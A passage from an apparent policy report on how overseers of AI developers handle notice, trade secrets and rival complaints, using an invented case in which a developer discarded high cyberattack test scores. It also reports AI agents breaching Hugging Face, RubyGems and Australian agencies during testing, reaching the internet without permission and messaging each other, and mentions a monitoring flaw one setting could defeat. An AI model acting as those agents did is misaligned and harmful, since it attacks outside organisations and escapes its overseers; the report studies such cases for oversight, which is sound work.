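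| Companies building on the model | Delay a launch; add their own filters | A late launch and doubts among their own customers |
| Organisations the model attacked | Change passwords; look for intruders | The cost of a search that finds nothing |
| Investors | Question the board; refuse new money; sell | A failed funding round or a fall in the share price |
| Grant-makers | Hold back a payment; ask for the results | Researchers on unrelated projects lose their pay |
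| Cloud partners | Preserve billing records; limit computing power | An outage for all the developer's customers |
| Government buyers | Postpone a contract; ask for an outside test | The developer loses a bid it should have won |
| Other authorities | Compel records or stop a release | Duplicate inquiries and one more place for a leak |

A false alarm mostly wastes the time of customers and attacked organisations. But if investors, funders and buyers act on it, the developer can permanently lose money.

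Many organisations belong in more than one row. Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic and own shares in it, and Microsoft has the same two roles at OpenAI. An overseer that asks a cloud provider to preserve records may therefore be alerting an investor. It can reduce this risk by asking for the records of all large computing jobs in a given month, without describing the allegation. A customer may also be a rival developer, in which case competition law and trade secrets limit what the overseer can share.

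### When the rules already require notice

| Who has to tell | Whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| University with US health funding | Office of Research Integrity | Within 30 days of deciding to investigate; immediately if there is danger |
| Institution with a Wellcome grant | Wellcome | When it opens a formal investigation |
| Company listed in the US | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after it judges a cyber incident to be material |
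| Company listed in the EU | The public | As soon as possible once it has inside information, with some room for delay |
| Signatory of the EU's Code of Practice | AI Office and national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after it learns of a serious incident, depending on the harm |
| Frontier developer in California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after it discovers a critical safety incident |
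| Frontier developer in California | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours, if death or serious injury is imminent |

Under the American rule on research misconduct, a university normally reports a case to the Office of Research Integrity only after deciding that it deserves an investigation. But it must tell the Office immediately, at any stage, if it has reason to believe that public health or safety is at risk, that federal money or interests are threatened, that the research should stop, or that someone may have broken the law. Wellcome, a London foundation and one of the world's largest private funders of research, expects to hear when a formal investigation of someone it funds begins. Few AI developers do their safety testing on grants like these, so a funder that wants early notice from a developer has to write it into the contract.

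No American rule requires a listed developer to announce a failed safety test as such. The four-day rule covers cyber incidents on or through the company's own systems, so it could apply if a model under test took over the company's servers, as happened at OpenAI. The company's periodic reports must describe material legal proceedings, including any it knows a government is planning. European market rules are stricter. They let a listed company delay announcing inside information only if it has a legitimate reason, can keep the news secret, and would not mislead the public by waiting. A developer could hardly meet the last condition if its published system card says the model passed.

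Incident reports mostly stay with governments. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that reports under the EU's rules go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. Neither those rules nor SB 53's incident rules require a developer to notify an organisation attacked by its model. Privacy law fills part of this gap, but only when personal data leaks.

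### Whether to tell people before the facts are settled

The best reason to notify people early is to protect them. Some people outside the case could act on a warning to prevent harm, and if an overseer waits for proof, the warning will sometimes come too late to help. This reason applies only when the recipient can do something. A company that runs Heron inside its own network can cut off the model's access in an afternoon, but someone who uses a hospital that might one day suffer a cyberattack can do nothing with the warning except worry.

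Another reason to tell people early is that they keep paying and signing contracts because they believe an account the overseer already doubts. This matters most for decisions that can't be reversed, such as rebuilding a product around one model. A customer with a monthly subscription loses less by hearing later, since it can cancel and ask for a refund.

The argument from honesty is that an overseer who stays silent becomes part of the deception. This argument is fairly weak for a regulator, which can decline to comment on every investigation so that its silence about one company doesn't imply the company did nothing wrong. It is much stronger for a developer's board, because directors who ask a funder for the next instalment while reading internal records of many failed tests are misleading that funder themselves.

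But the allegation may be false. The Attorney General's staff first gave the Heron allegation a 30% probability of being true. At that probability, seven in ten accusations like it would be wrong, and a company can lose a contract over a suspicion as easily as over a finding. Leaks add to the unfairness. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking, a notice to five people has about a 10% chance of getting out, and a notice to 40 has about 55%.

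An investor who sells shares after a private warning passes the loss to a buyer who didn't get one. The warning reduces investors' total losses only if it stops somebody from putting in new money. Trading on it may be illegal, and American rules forbid a listed company from giving material news to favoured investors first unless they agree to keep it confidential. A detailed notice may also reach the developer, and each detail helps it work out who made the report.

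These objections mostly concern the accusation of concealment, but people need only the facts about the danger to protect themselves. A customer that learns Heron's cyberattack score may be too low can restrict Heron without hearing that anyone hid anything. Some invented dollar figures illustrate how much less certainty a warning requires than an accusation. Suppose a warning costs a customer $5,000 in staff time and would save it $200,000 if the danger is real. The warning is worth sending if the probability of danger is above 2.5%. Now suppose that telling investors Larkfield was hiding failures would cost the company $30 million if the claim were false and save investors $20 million if it were true. The office would need to be at least 60% sure, and the staff's estimate before they began their review was 56%.

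The separation isn't perfect, because a customer who hears that a published score may be too low will guess that something is wrong with the system card, and may tell others. But that guess does less damage than an official accusation, and the customer has a good claim to know about a danger on its own network, whatever Larkfield's motives were.

### A graded rule

| When | Who hears | What they hear |
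|---|---|---|
| As soon as evidence of danger is credible and specific | People the model could hurt, and authorities able to protect them | What the model may do and how to guard against it |
| When a formal case opens | Funders, government buyers and others with a decision to make | A neutral notice that the case exists |
| When the case ends | Everyone who had an earlier notice, and readers of any false document | The findings, with reasons |
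| If the allegation fails | Everyone who had an earlier notice | A correction, sent by the same route |

Overseers notify funders only once a formal case opens. By then someone has checked the allegation, and because overseers tell funders only that an investigation has begun, the notice will be true even if the allegation is false. Funders can then question the developer themselves and use any rights their contracts give them.

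The rule needs a few exceptions. If a funder or buyer is about to make a commitment that it can't undo, the overseer should send the neutral notice during the preliminary review and say that a review is under way. If the developer is publicly traded and the news could move its share price, the overseer should tell the public at the same time as the funders. If the overseer expects a warning to reach the developer, it should send the preservation letter first, which delays the warning by hours at most.

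A correction rarely reaches as many people as the original news, so the overseer should keep a list of everyone it told and ask each of them to forward any correction to anyone they told. Under the American research rule, universities are similarly expected to make reasonable efforts, when asked, to restore the reputation of someone they have cleared.

### Who learned what after the attack on Hugging Face

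OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the companies have since published enough dates to test this rule. The case involved an attack during testing rather than a hidden test result, but the question of whom to tell first was the same.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | JFrog, a software company | Its product Artifactory had a security flaw |
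| By 16 July | Law enforcement, then the public | An unidentified AI agent system had broken into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI's models were probably responsible |
| By 21 July | European Commission | OpenAI's first account of the attack |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible |
| 28 July | The public | The agents had also used accounts on four other services |
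| 10–24 September | Four Australian agencies | OpenAI's models had accessed their websites in June |
| By 26 September | More than 100 organisations in total | OpenAI's agents had been active on their sites or services |

Hugging Face went public without knowing who had attacked it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that the attacker had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, that it was still checking whether customer data was affected, and that it would contact affected parties directly. It had also reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. This was a good early notice because the company told people what to worry about without accusing anyone.

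It may also have helped OpenAI recognise its own part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, when it asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this a day earlier.) On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face again to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in, and the two companies realised that they might be investigating the same event. People who receive a notice may hold evidence that the sender lacks, which is another reason to send one early.

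OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware. For most of that time, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. By its own account, it told Hugging Face the same day it linked its agents to the attack, and disclosed the incident publicly the next day. A rule about when to tell people would have changed little here, because a company can't report an attack until it knows about it.

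OpenAI had earlier chances to notice, though, and its own staff were the first people who needed a warning. Its technical report describes agents using exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as 13 May. On 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on Artifactory, which supplies software packages to the test environment, and reaching the internet without permission. An alert on 27 June led responders to the messages again, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. When agents' activity knocked Artifactory out on 4 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand why these messages mattered. OpenAI reported the software flaw to JFrog within two days and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents found another flaw and reached the internet again on 8 July.

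OpenAI told the Commission before the public found out, The Indian Express reported. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* says a spokesman confirmed the notification on 23 July. Telling a regulator before the public is sensible if it doesn't delay telling the victim, and there is no sign that it did.

The owners of the other affected services depended on OpenAI to find them. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described four accounts on four services that the models had entered with publicly exposed credentials. The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said it would continue to notify the services' owners directly. Also naming the services publicly would have added little protection and might have attracted other intruders.

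### The late notices to Australia and RubyGems

OpenAI did much worse in Australia. In June, one of its models got into a Medicare statistics service run by Services Australia. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model ran commands and retrieved internal files and credentials, but no individual patient records. OpenAI discovered this during a review in mid-August and told the agencies in September, through a general email address.

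Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026) dates the notices to the four affected agencies between 10 and 24 September. So after taking about two months to notice the breach, OpenAI took at least three more weeks to send the first notice. During those weeks, OpenAI did not warn Services Australia to change the stolen credentials. This is the clearest violation of the graded rule in the episode, because OpenAI knew whom its model had harmed and the victim could have acted on a warning. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the company admitted it should have notified the government sooner.

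The size of OpenAI's log search explains why it found some incidents late, but not why it stayed silent for weeks after finding a serious one, since a first warning needs only a few lines. Infobae reports that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of logs, using nearly 7,000 specialised chips at more than half a million dollars a day. Sam Altman said the company was prioritising by severity and trying to balance transparency against the time the search took, according to *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*, by Metz, Stone and Bleiberg.

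In other cases, outsiders disclosed the incident first. In May, hundreds of malicious packages flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, and its staff had to suspend new sign-ups. In September, researchers traced the attack to OpenAI's agents and said the company had not told RubyGems (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). Willison points out that OpenAI either couldn't find the attack in its logs or had found it and kept quiet, and that both are bad. The difference matters to an overseer because only the second would mean that OpenAI knew about the attack, which concealment requires.

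OpenAI did know about another episode, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company decided not to disclose it, and later explained that it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Those may be fair reasons not to issue a public statement, but OpenAI still had good reason to email the wiki's owner.

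By late September OpenAI was sending notices much more freely. Infobae reports that it notifies an organisation if a model bypassed the organisation's security controls without permission or affected the availability of its service. When OpenAI is unsure whether data was meant to be public, it sends the notice anyway. It also says that a notice doesn't mean anyone accessed private information or compromised a system. A low threshold suits protective notices, and the disclaimer limits the alarm. But with more than 100 recipients, OpenAI should say in the first line how serious each case is, or the agency with stolen credentials may treat its notice as no more urgent than one about spam.

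### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI's framework of 16 September covers cases where its models act against their instructions or goals. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then review it and assign it to a track. Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

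| Track | Type of case | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further checking needed | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Some technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, often involving outside parties | No fixed time |

The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face would have gone on its slowest reporting track. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* adds that this track includes cases where OpenAI may have to notify third parties. A report about a model that invented figures in a test could therefore be public within six business days, while there is no deadline for publishing a case with a victim outside the company.

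Delaying publication can be reasonable, because publishing the details of an attack before the victim has repaired its systems could help other attackers, and complex cases take longer to understand. Software companies have long reported security flaws privately to the software's maker before telling the public. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how it reports flaws to vendors and to the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The framework also lets OpenAI publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. But developers need a separate deadline for telling victims. Two days after staff identify the victim would be reasonable, and would match the shortest deadline in the Code of Practice.

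The framework also leaves the decision with the company. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI was acting voluntarily because the industry has no explicit disclosure standards. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Until such a route exists, outsiders have little means of checking what OpenAI leaves out. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 of its more than 80 losses of control by the time of filing. The gap doesn't prove concealment, because the company had told the state the total and may still be investigating some of the incidents. But an overseer could ask which track each unpublished case is on and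 how long it has been there.

The procedure could be more useful to investigators than to the public. If an engineer flags a bad result and a manager overrules them, the company will have a dated record of who knew what. Such evidence is usually missing when investigators try to prove the knowledge element. Larkfield has no such procedure, which is partly why nobody can yet say whether its executives knew about Heron's three high scores.

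### Telling people about Heron

Larkfield confirmed the five scores five days before the planned release. The Attorney General's staff then asked who was already using Heron and learned of the eight preview customers. They gave Larkfield until the next morning to warn each one that Heron might be better at breaking into computer networks than its system card stated, and to tell them not to give it passwords or access to live systems until further tests were complete.

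Larkfield objected that the high scores were invalid. The office let it add a sentence saying so, because customers can take the precaution whichever side is right. It did not let the company wait for the transcripts before sending the warning. If Larkfield had refused to send it, the office would have contacted the customers itself. One of the eight customers had given Heron an administrator's password, and changed it the same day.

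The foundation and the state agency heard nothing at that point, since neither was running the model. Three days later, when the formal investigation opened, the office sent both of them a neutral notice:

> The California Attorney General's office is investigating whether Larkfield accurately described the safety testing of its Heron model. The office has made no finding against Larkfield or anyone who works there, and will write to you again when the investigation ends.

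The notice leaves out the cyberattack test and the number of runs, because either could help identify the contractor. It doesn't use the word "concealed", which would suggest the office had already reached a conclusion. It contains nothing from Larkfield's private records, since California law restricts what officials may reveal from records they subpoena. An attorney general who normally refuses to confirm investigations may hesitate to send even this much. The office could instead require Larkfield to send the notice unchanged, as a condition of the agreement to hold Heron back.

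After receiving the notice, the foundation held back the $2 million, since its contract let it delay a payment for 60 days while it made enquiries, but it kept paying the salaries of researchers on an unrelated project. The state agency postponed its choice and asked both bidders for an outside test. The office also shared the system card and the five scores with the EU's AI Office in confidence, but not the names of the contractor or the engineer.

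The ten re-runs gave the preview customers a second reason for caution, so the office sent them the average score and its margin of error. It sent the funders nothing new, because Larkfield had not yet answered the draft findings. Larkfield agreed to tell other readers of the system card, in a dated line at the top, that its cyberattack results were under review.

If Larkfield's answer persuades the office that nobody hid anything, the office will write to all eleven recipients to say so, and the foundation will have no reason to withhold the $2 million. The office will also tell the eight customers whether Heron is over the limit, because that danger doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The foundation has replied asking for the transcripts of all 15 runs, which Larkfield says contain trade secrets.

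## Trade secrets and competition between developers

A week after the foundation asks for Heron's transcripts, the Attorney General's office hears from Marrowby, which is bidding against Larkfield for the state agency's contract. Marrowby has read on Heron's system card that the cyberattack results are under review. It files a public-records request for the transcripts and urges the office to keep Heron off the market for six months. Staff have to work out which parts of their file are secret and from whom.

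### Four kinds of secret in a case file

| Kind of secret | Example from the Heron file | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The design of Larkfield's testing tools; a cloud provider's logs of other customers' jobs | The owner, the overseer, and outside lawyers and experts under a duty of secrecy |
| Details that would help someone cause harm | The working steps of a network break-in | The developer, and the few staff and experts who need them |
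| Personal data and the source's identity | Junior engineers' names; the contractor's name | Only people who can't do their part of the case without them |
| The overseer's working papers | A reviewer's memo on weak points in the case | The overseer |

Who should decide on disclosure depends on the kind of secret. Larkfield can agree to publish its own trade secrets, but its consent shouldn't decide whether working attack steps go online, because publishing them would put other companies at risk. The contractor should decide whether to reveal their own identity. An overseer's working papers stay private so that staff can note weak points in their case without the developer reading them, but the overseer should still give the developer any evidence in the developer's favour.

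Larkfield's trade secrets matter when a rival, a funder or a journalist asks for a document, but they are no reason to withhold it from Larkfield itself.

Larkfield has marked all 3,000 pages of transcripts as trade secrets. Staff ask it to justify the claim page by page, and their expert checks the answers.

| What the pages contain | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Routine commands using public software | 2,400 | 80% |
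| Working attack steps | 450 | 15% |
| The design of Larkfield's testing tools | 90 | 3% |
| Names of staff | 60 | 2% |

Staff would have kept 2,400 harmless pages secret if they had accepted the blanket secrecy claim, and released 450 dangerous ones if they had rejected it outright. A full check takes about 100 hours at two minutes a page, so the developer should do most of the checking and the overseer should check a random sample. If many of the sampled claims are baseless, the overseer can send the whole set back.

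### How the European Commission opens its file

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who applies the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it once it is no longer needed. The article makes an exception for cases listed in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing misconduct to protect the public interest. The Commission may share confidential information with a foreign regulator only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. California could therefore send Heron's scores to the AI Office and get none of Larkfield's documents in return.

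The European Commission's regulation of July 2026 sets out how an accused developer gets to see the evidence:

1. The developer can't read the file until the Commission has sent its preliminary findings.
2. The Commission can require whoever supplied a document to justify each claim of secrecy, provide a readable redacted copy and briefly describe what each redaction covers. If the supplier doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.
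3. The developer receives every document that the findings mention, with the secrets redacted.
4. A confidentiality ring, a named group of the developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, may read the whole file without redactions. They may not work for the developer or tell it what they read. The Commission can make them read some documents at its own offices.
5. Within a week, members of the ring can ask for a redacted copy of another document to show the developer, or for someone else to join the ring. The Commission grants this only if the defence can't do without it.
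6. In exceptional cases the Commission can keep a document even from the ring, if the harm to whoever supplied it would outweigh its importance to the defence.

The developer has no right to see the Commission's internal documents, but the Commission may disclose and use any information it needs to prove an infringement. A company therefore can't block a case by marking the decisive log confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim of secrecy, the information's owner has a week to object. The Commission must then give reasons and wait at least another week before disclosing anything, so the owner has time to go to court.

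The ring is most useful when the file contains other companies' documents, such as a rival's answers to the same questions. But the lawyers can't discuss what they read with the people who understand it best. If a cloud provider's log seems to record a sixth run of Heron's test, Larkfield's lawyers can't show the log to the engineer who might recognise that run as a crash. The lawyers need a good technical expert in the ring, or a redacted copy that the engineer can read.

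Members of the confidentiality ring may read "all documents" on the file, which taken literally includes a whistleblower's message. To protect the whistleblower, the Commission would have to rely on the exception for harmful disclosure, so it should remove names and other identifying details before it opens the file. The Commission can also order an interim measure before it opens proceedings, so a developer could lose the right to sell a model weeks before it can read the evidence. A fair order would set out the main facts in enough detail for the developer to challenge them.

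### Trade secrets and public-records requests in California

California has no equivalent of the Commission's file-access procedure. Before a lawsuit, Larkfield sees only what the Attorney General's office chooses to show it. Once a lawsuit begins, it can demand documents through the court, and a judge can allow only outside lawyers and experts to see a rival's secrets, much like a confidentiality ring.

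| | European Commission | California Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer can demand the evidence | After preliminary findings | After the state sues |
| Who protects other companies' secrets | The Commission, through the ring | A judge, through a protective order |
| Whether the public can get the file | Rarely during an investigation | Investigation records are exempt; court filings are open unless a judge seals them |
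| Whether secrecy can block proof | No | Not if it would help to conceal a fraud |

California protects records more strictly than many companies expect. An official who reveals private business information from subpoenaed records, outside the permitted uses, commits a misdemeanour. The state's Public Records Act exempts the Attorney General's investigation files, even after a case closes. SB 53 separately exempts incident reports, developers' risk summaries and reports from covered employees. The contractor isn't a covered employee, so protection for the contractor's message depends on the exemption for investigation files.

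The office can therefore refuse Marrowby's request. But it could lose that right by showing the foundation any transcripts, because under the Act an agency that gives an exempt record to one member of the public generally can't refuse it to others. If the foundation is to see any, Larkfield should show them itself.

Secrets are harder to keep once the state sues. California judges can seal a court record only if an overriding interest outweighs the public's right to see it, and must seal no more than necessary. The state's evidence code lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, unless doing so would "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". In a case about a concealed test result, the developer could lose that protection for much of what it most wants to withhold.

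### Allegations that rivals make or amplify

Marrowby has an obvious motive to complain. If half of Heron's $40 million a month went to Marrowby during a delay, a complaint that cost $100,000 to prepare would be worth filing even if it had only a 0.5% chance of delaying Heron by a month. Since Marrowby would probably complain whether or not Larkfield had hidden anything, staff can infer almost nothing from the fact that it complained.

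The letter from Marrowby's lawyers may still be useful. They point out that a methods page on Larkfield's website says its staff repeat any test run they throw out. Larkfield threw out three runs and repeated none. The overseer's staff can confirm this discrepancy in minutes, and the page may itself be a misleading statement. They log the discrepancy as a separate allegation so that a rival's letter doesn't prolong the hold on Heron.

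American drug law offers a tested way to handle safety complaints from competitors. Makers of brand-name drugs used to petition the FDA with safety concerns just as a cheaper copy was about to win approval. Congress responded in 2007 by barring the agency from delaying an approval because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health. Petitioners must also certify when they first learned of the information and who is paying them. *Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016) found that the FDA rejected 92% of the petitions covered by this law between 2011 and 2015.

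AI overseers could adopt both rules. A complainant that has known about a danger for months and reports it the week before a launch should have to explain the delay. Filing a complaint shouldn't by itself stop a release, but evidence of danger in the complaint can. Overseers can't count on antitrust law to deter abuse, because American courts protect companies that petition the government, even for selfish reasons, unless the petition is a sham. A petition is a sham only if it is baseless and the petitioner is using the process itself to hurt a competitor.

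A rival developer can also make one allegation look like several by briefing a journalist, a campaign group and a friendly customer, who then each write to the regulator. Staff should ask each of them where they first heard the claim, as they would with people who may be repeating an AI system's account.

Experts need similar checks. The Commission checks an expert's contracts from at least the previous 12 months, which can also reveal ties to a rival. It must also consider whether it has used the expert before, since someone who relies on its appointments may be reluctant to disappoint it. The Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt, but a developer's objection alone is enough only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify. This standard stops a developer from removing every expert it dislikes.

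Experts can also take what they learn to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues, writing about evaluators who work inside developers' offices, suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join a competitor. They note that evaluators under this restriction could pose less risk than the developer's own staff, who may be free to move directly to a rival. California law, however, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job, so a cooling-off period there may need a statute. The EU's milder regulation requires members of a confidentiality ring who join the accused developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation to report the move and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

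The evaluator that ran Heron's ten re-runs had tested a model for Marrowby eight months earlier. The office told Larkfield this before the runs began, and Larkfield didn't object. Because the evaluator recorded every prompt and output, Larkfield can have someone else score the runs again if it now has doubts.

### What developers may tell each other about safety

A failed test at one developer can matter to the others. If Heron's transcripts reveal a way past the filters that several companies use, those companies should hear about it quickly. But the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their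 losses.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, an October 2026 law-firm analysis, separates subjects that resemble ordinary cybersecurity sharing from those closer to violating antitrust law. The table applies that division to a case like Heron's.

| Information | Antitrust risk | Sensible route |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that gets past several developers' filters | Low | Directly, or through an industry body |
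| An incident report, or a flaw in a shared test | Low | An industry body or a testing institute |
| An unreleased model's test scores | Higher: they reveal its abilities | A regulator or testing institute, until release |
| Release dates, or how long a fix will take | High: they help rivals plan | A regulator only |
| A joint promise to hold models back | Highest: it limits output | Only after legal advice, and preferably under a new law |

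A regulator that passes information between developers should make sure they don't use it to make a deal with each other. It can tell every developer about an attack, but it shouldn't tell Marrowby when Larkfield expects to fix Heron. Larkfield's promise to hold Heron for 30 days is an agreement with the state, not with a competitor. If the regulator wants three developers to wait, it should negotiate with each one separately.

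There is little official guidance on collaboration between competitors. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published by aicentral, reports that the US Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines in December 2024, including the "safety zones" that exempted some projects from challenge. In February 2026 the two agencies asked what new guidance should cover, and listed information sharing as a possible topic. Two months later the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said his team talked every day about how to support the AI industry while preventing unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

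In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a limited antitrust exemption for safety work. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, said he was considering an update to the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which told companies that sharing technical details of threats was unlikely to break the law. He also offered to meet any developer with a concern. No developer had asked to meet, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, although OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks.

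Several people doubt that the present rules are enough. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint work even when it is clearly beneficial. A Lawfare analysis, cited by the International Center for Law & Economics, noted that a 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic covered only released models, and suggested that antitrust concerns may keep unreleased ones out of such projects. The companies could have had other reasons, since an unreleased model is also a trade secret. Lawfare proposed that the agencies announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

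That would help with regulators but wouldn't bind private plaintiffs. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit alleging that leading developers coordinated to slow AI's progress. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing statutes only partly protect such agreements. One of them, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses for partners that notify the government.

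The case against a broad exemption is that a safety standard can also keep competitors out. aicentral points out that a company that helps set a threshold influences when its rivals' models can pass. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts distinguishes safety cooperation from coordination that limits output or protects established companies, and thinks careful talks on common standards may be lawful in Europe if they don't obstruct newcomers.

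Developers need clearer guidance on sharing vulnerabilities rather than an exemption, and updating the 2014 statement would provide most of it. Legislators should decide openly whether to allow agreements to slow development. Antitrust law doesn't excuse concealment in either case, since nothing in it stops a developer from telling its regulator or the public about its own failed test.

### Rivals that nobody is investigating

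While Larkfield waits, Marrowby can sell a model that nobody has checked. Every ten days of the hold costs Larkfield about $13 million in sales, though some customers will buy later. The hold may not make the public safer if customers switch to a rival's model that breaks into just as many networks.

The overseer can reduce this unfairness by asking every developer the same questions, checking some releases at random, or keeping the investigation short.

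Parallel questions are the most useful in the Heron case. Staff can learn what is normal in the industry by asking ten developers how often they discard test runs and whether they look at the scores first. Larkfield's decision to discard three of five runs after seeing the scores would look much worse if its rivals always decide before seeing them. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may demand records just to satisfy itself that a company is obeying the law, and California's courts apply the same principle to state investigators. In the EU, Article 78 limits requests to strictly necessary data, so the Commission should explain why it needs each developer's answer.

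Besides safety questions, the Commission's first requests included copyright questions for companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined its informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission also declined to name the recipients, as Boursorama reported, which reduced the stigma of receiving a request.

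Later steps have treated developers less evenly. One of Meta's models also broke into another company's systems during testing, as Charnock and colleagues note, but reports of planned EU cases name only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission may have good reasons for the difference, but its choices would be easier to trust if it published its criteria for deciding which companies to investigate.

Random checks spread the burden more fairly, but they deter less than one might expect. Suppose an overseer checks one release in five and examines two of its ten safety-relevant tests. A developer that hid one failed test would have a 20% chance of being checked and, if checked, a 20% chance that the check covered that test, so its overall chance of being caught would be 4%. Since hiding Heron's failure would be worth $80 million, a fine would have to exceed $2 billion to make hiding it unprofitable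 on average. If the overseer instead asks for a table of every run of all ten tests and compares it with computing bills, the chance of catching the developer could rise to 20%, and the necessary fine would fall to $400 million. Checking one release in five can't catch more than 20% of hidden failures on average, so overseers still need whistleblowers.

Random checks also help developers that accept outside scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments expose well-intentioned companies to legal and reputational risks while shielding those that don't take part. A developer that refuses all outside evaluators should be at least as likely to face a random check as one that invites them.

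A short deadline for the overseer's decision helps any developer under investigation, guilty or not. The EU's regulation sets no date by which the Commission must decide, apart from the time limits for imposing a fine. An overseer that is holding back a model should announce its own deadline and pause it only when the developer is late in providing records. If the overseer instead promises to decide within 30 days whatever happens, a developer can avoid an adverse finding by handing over its records on day 29, when there is too little time left to review them.

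On balance, when overseers put a hold on a model with close competitors, they should ask the competing developers similar questions, and they should routinely run random checks. They shouldn't delay action against a dangerous model until they have examined everyone else's. Acting first against Larkfield is unfair to it, but staff found that the transcripts didn't support its explanation, and the public shouldn't bear the risk of its model just because Marrowby's might be no safer.

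### Whether secrecy protects safety more than it protects companies

Developers often say that they withhold test details for safety. Charnock and colleagues describe the best evidence for this, a flaw that a METR evaluator found in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. Changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made the activity much less likely to be monitored. If Anthropic had published the flaw before fixing it, an attacker or a misbehaving agent could have exploited it. Test questions also lose their value once they leak, because developers may train models on them, deliberately or not.

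Secrecy can also help in less obvious ways. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer reveals it is moving more computing power to internal AI research, it may push rivals to do the same. And companies will give evaluators deeper access if they trust the evaluators not to pass on what they find.

The first argument against the developers' claim is that an allegation of concealment is usually about how a developer handled its test results. To show that Larkfield misled people, the office needs to know how many runs there were, their dates and scores, and who decided to discard three of the runs. None of this would help anyone break into a network. Larkfield has good reason to want secrecy, since disclosure would embarrass it and cost it sales, but that is a poor reason for the public to accept it.

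Companies also reveal sensitive information when it makes them look good. Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with its Mythos Preview model, and competitors can learn a lot about its internal research from that figure. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can avoid most of the real risks of disclosure by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted evaluators. They concede that a regulator may still dislike what it reads, but oversight is meant to expose developers to that risk.

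An overseer can separate many of the good trade secret claims from the bad ones by asking whether the developer would have published the same kind of information if the result had been good. Larkfield published the scores of 8 and 9, so it can't plausibly call the scores of 12, 13 and 14 trade secrets. It has never published a working attack, whatever the score, so its claim over those pages is much stronger. This test doesn't help with a developer that never publishes scores. The overseer then has to ask who could do harm with the information and how.

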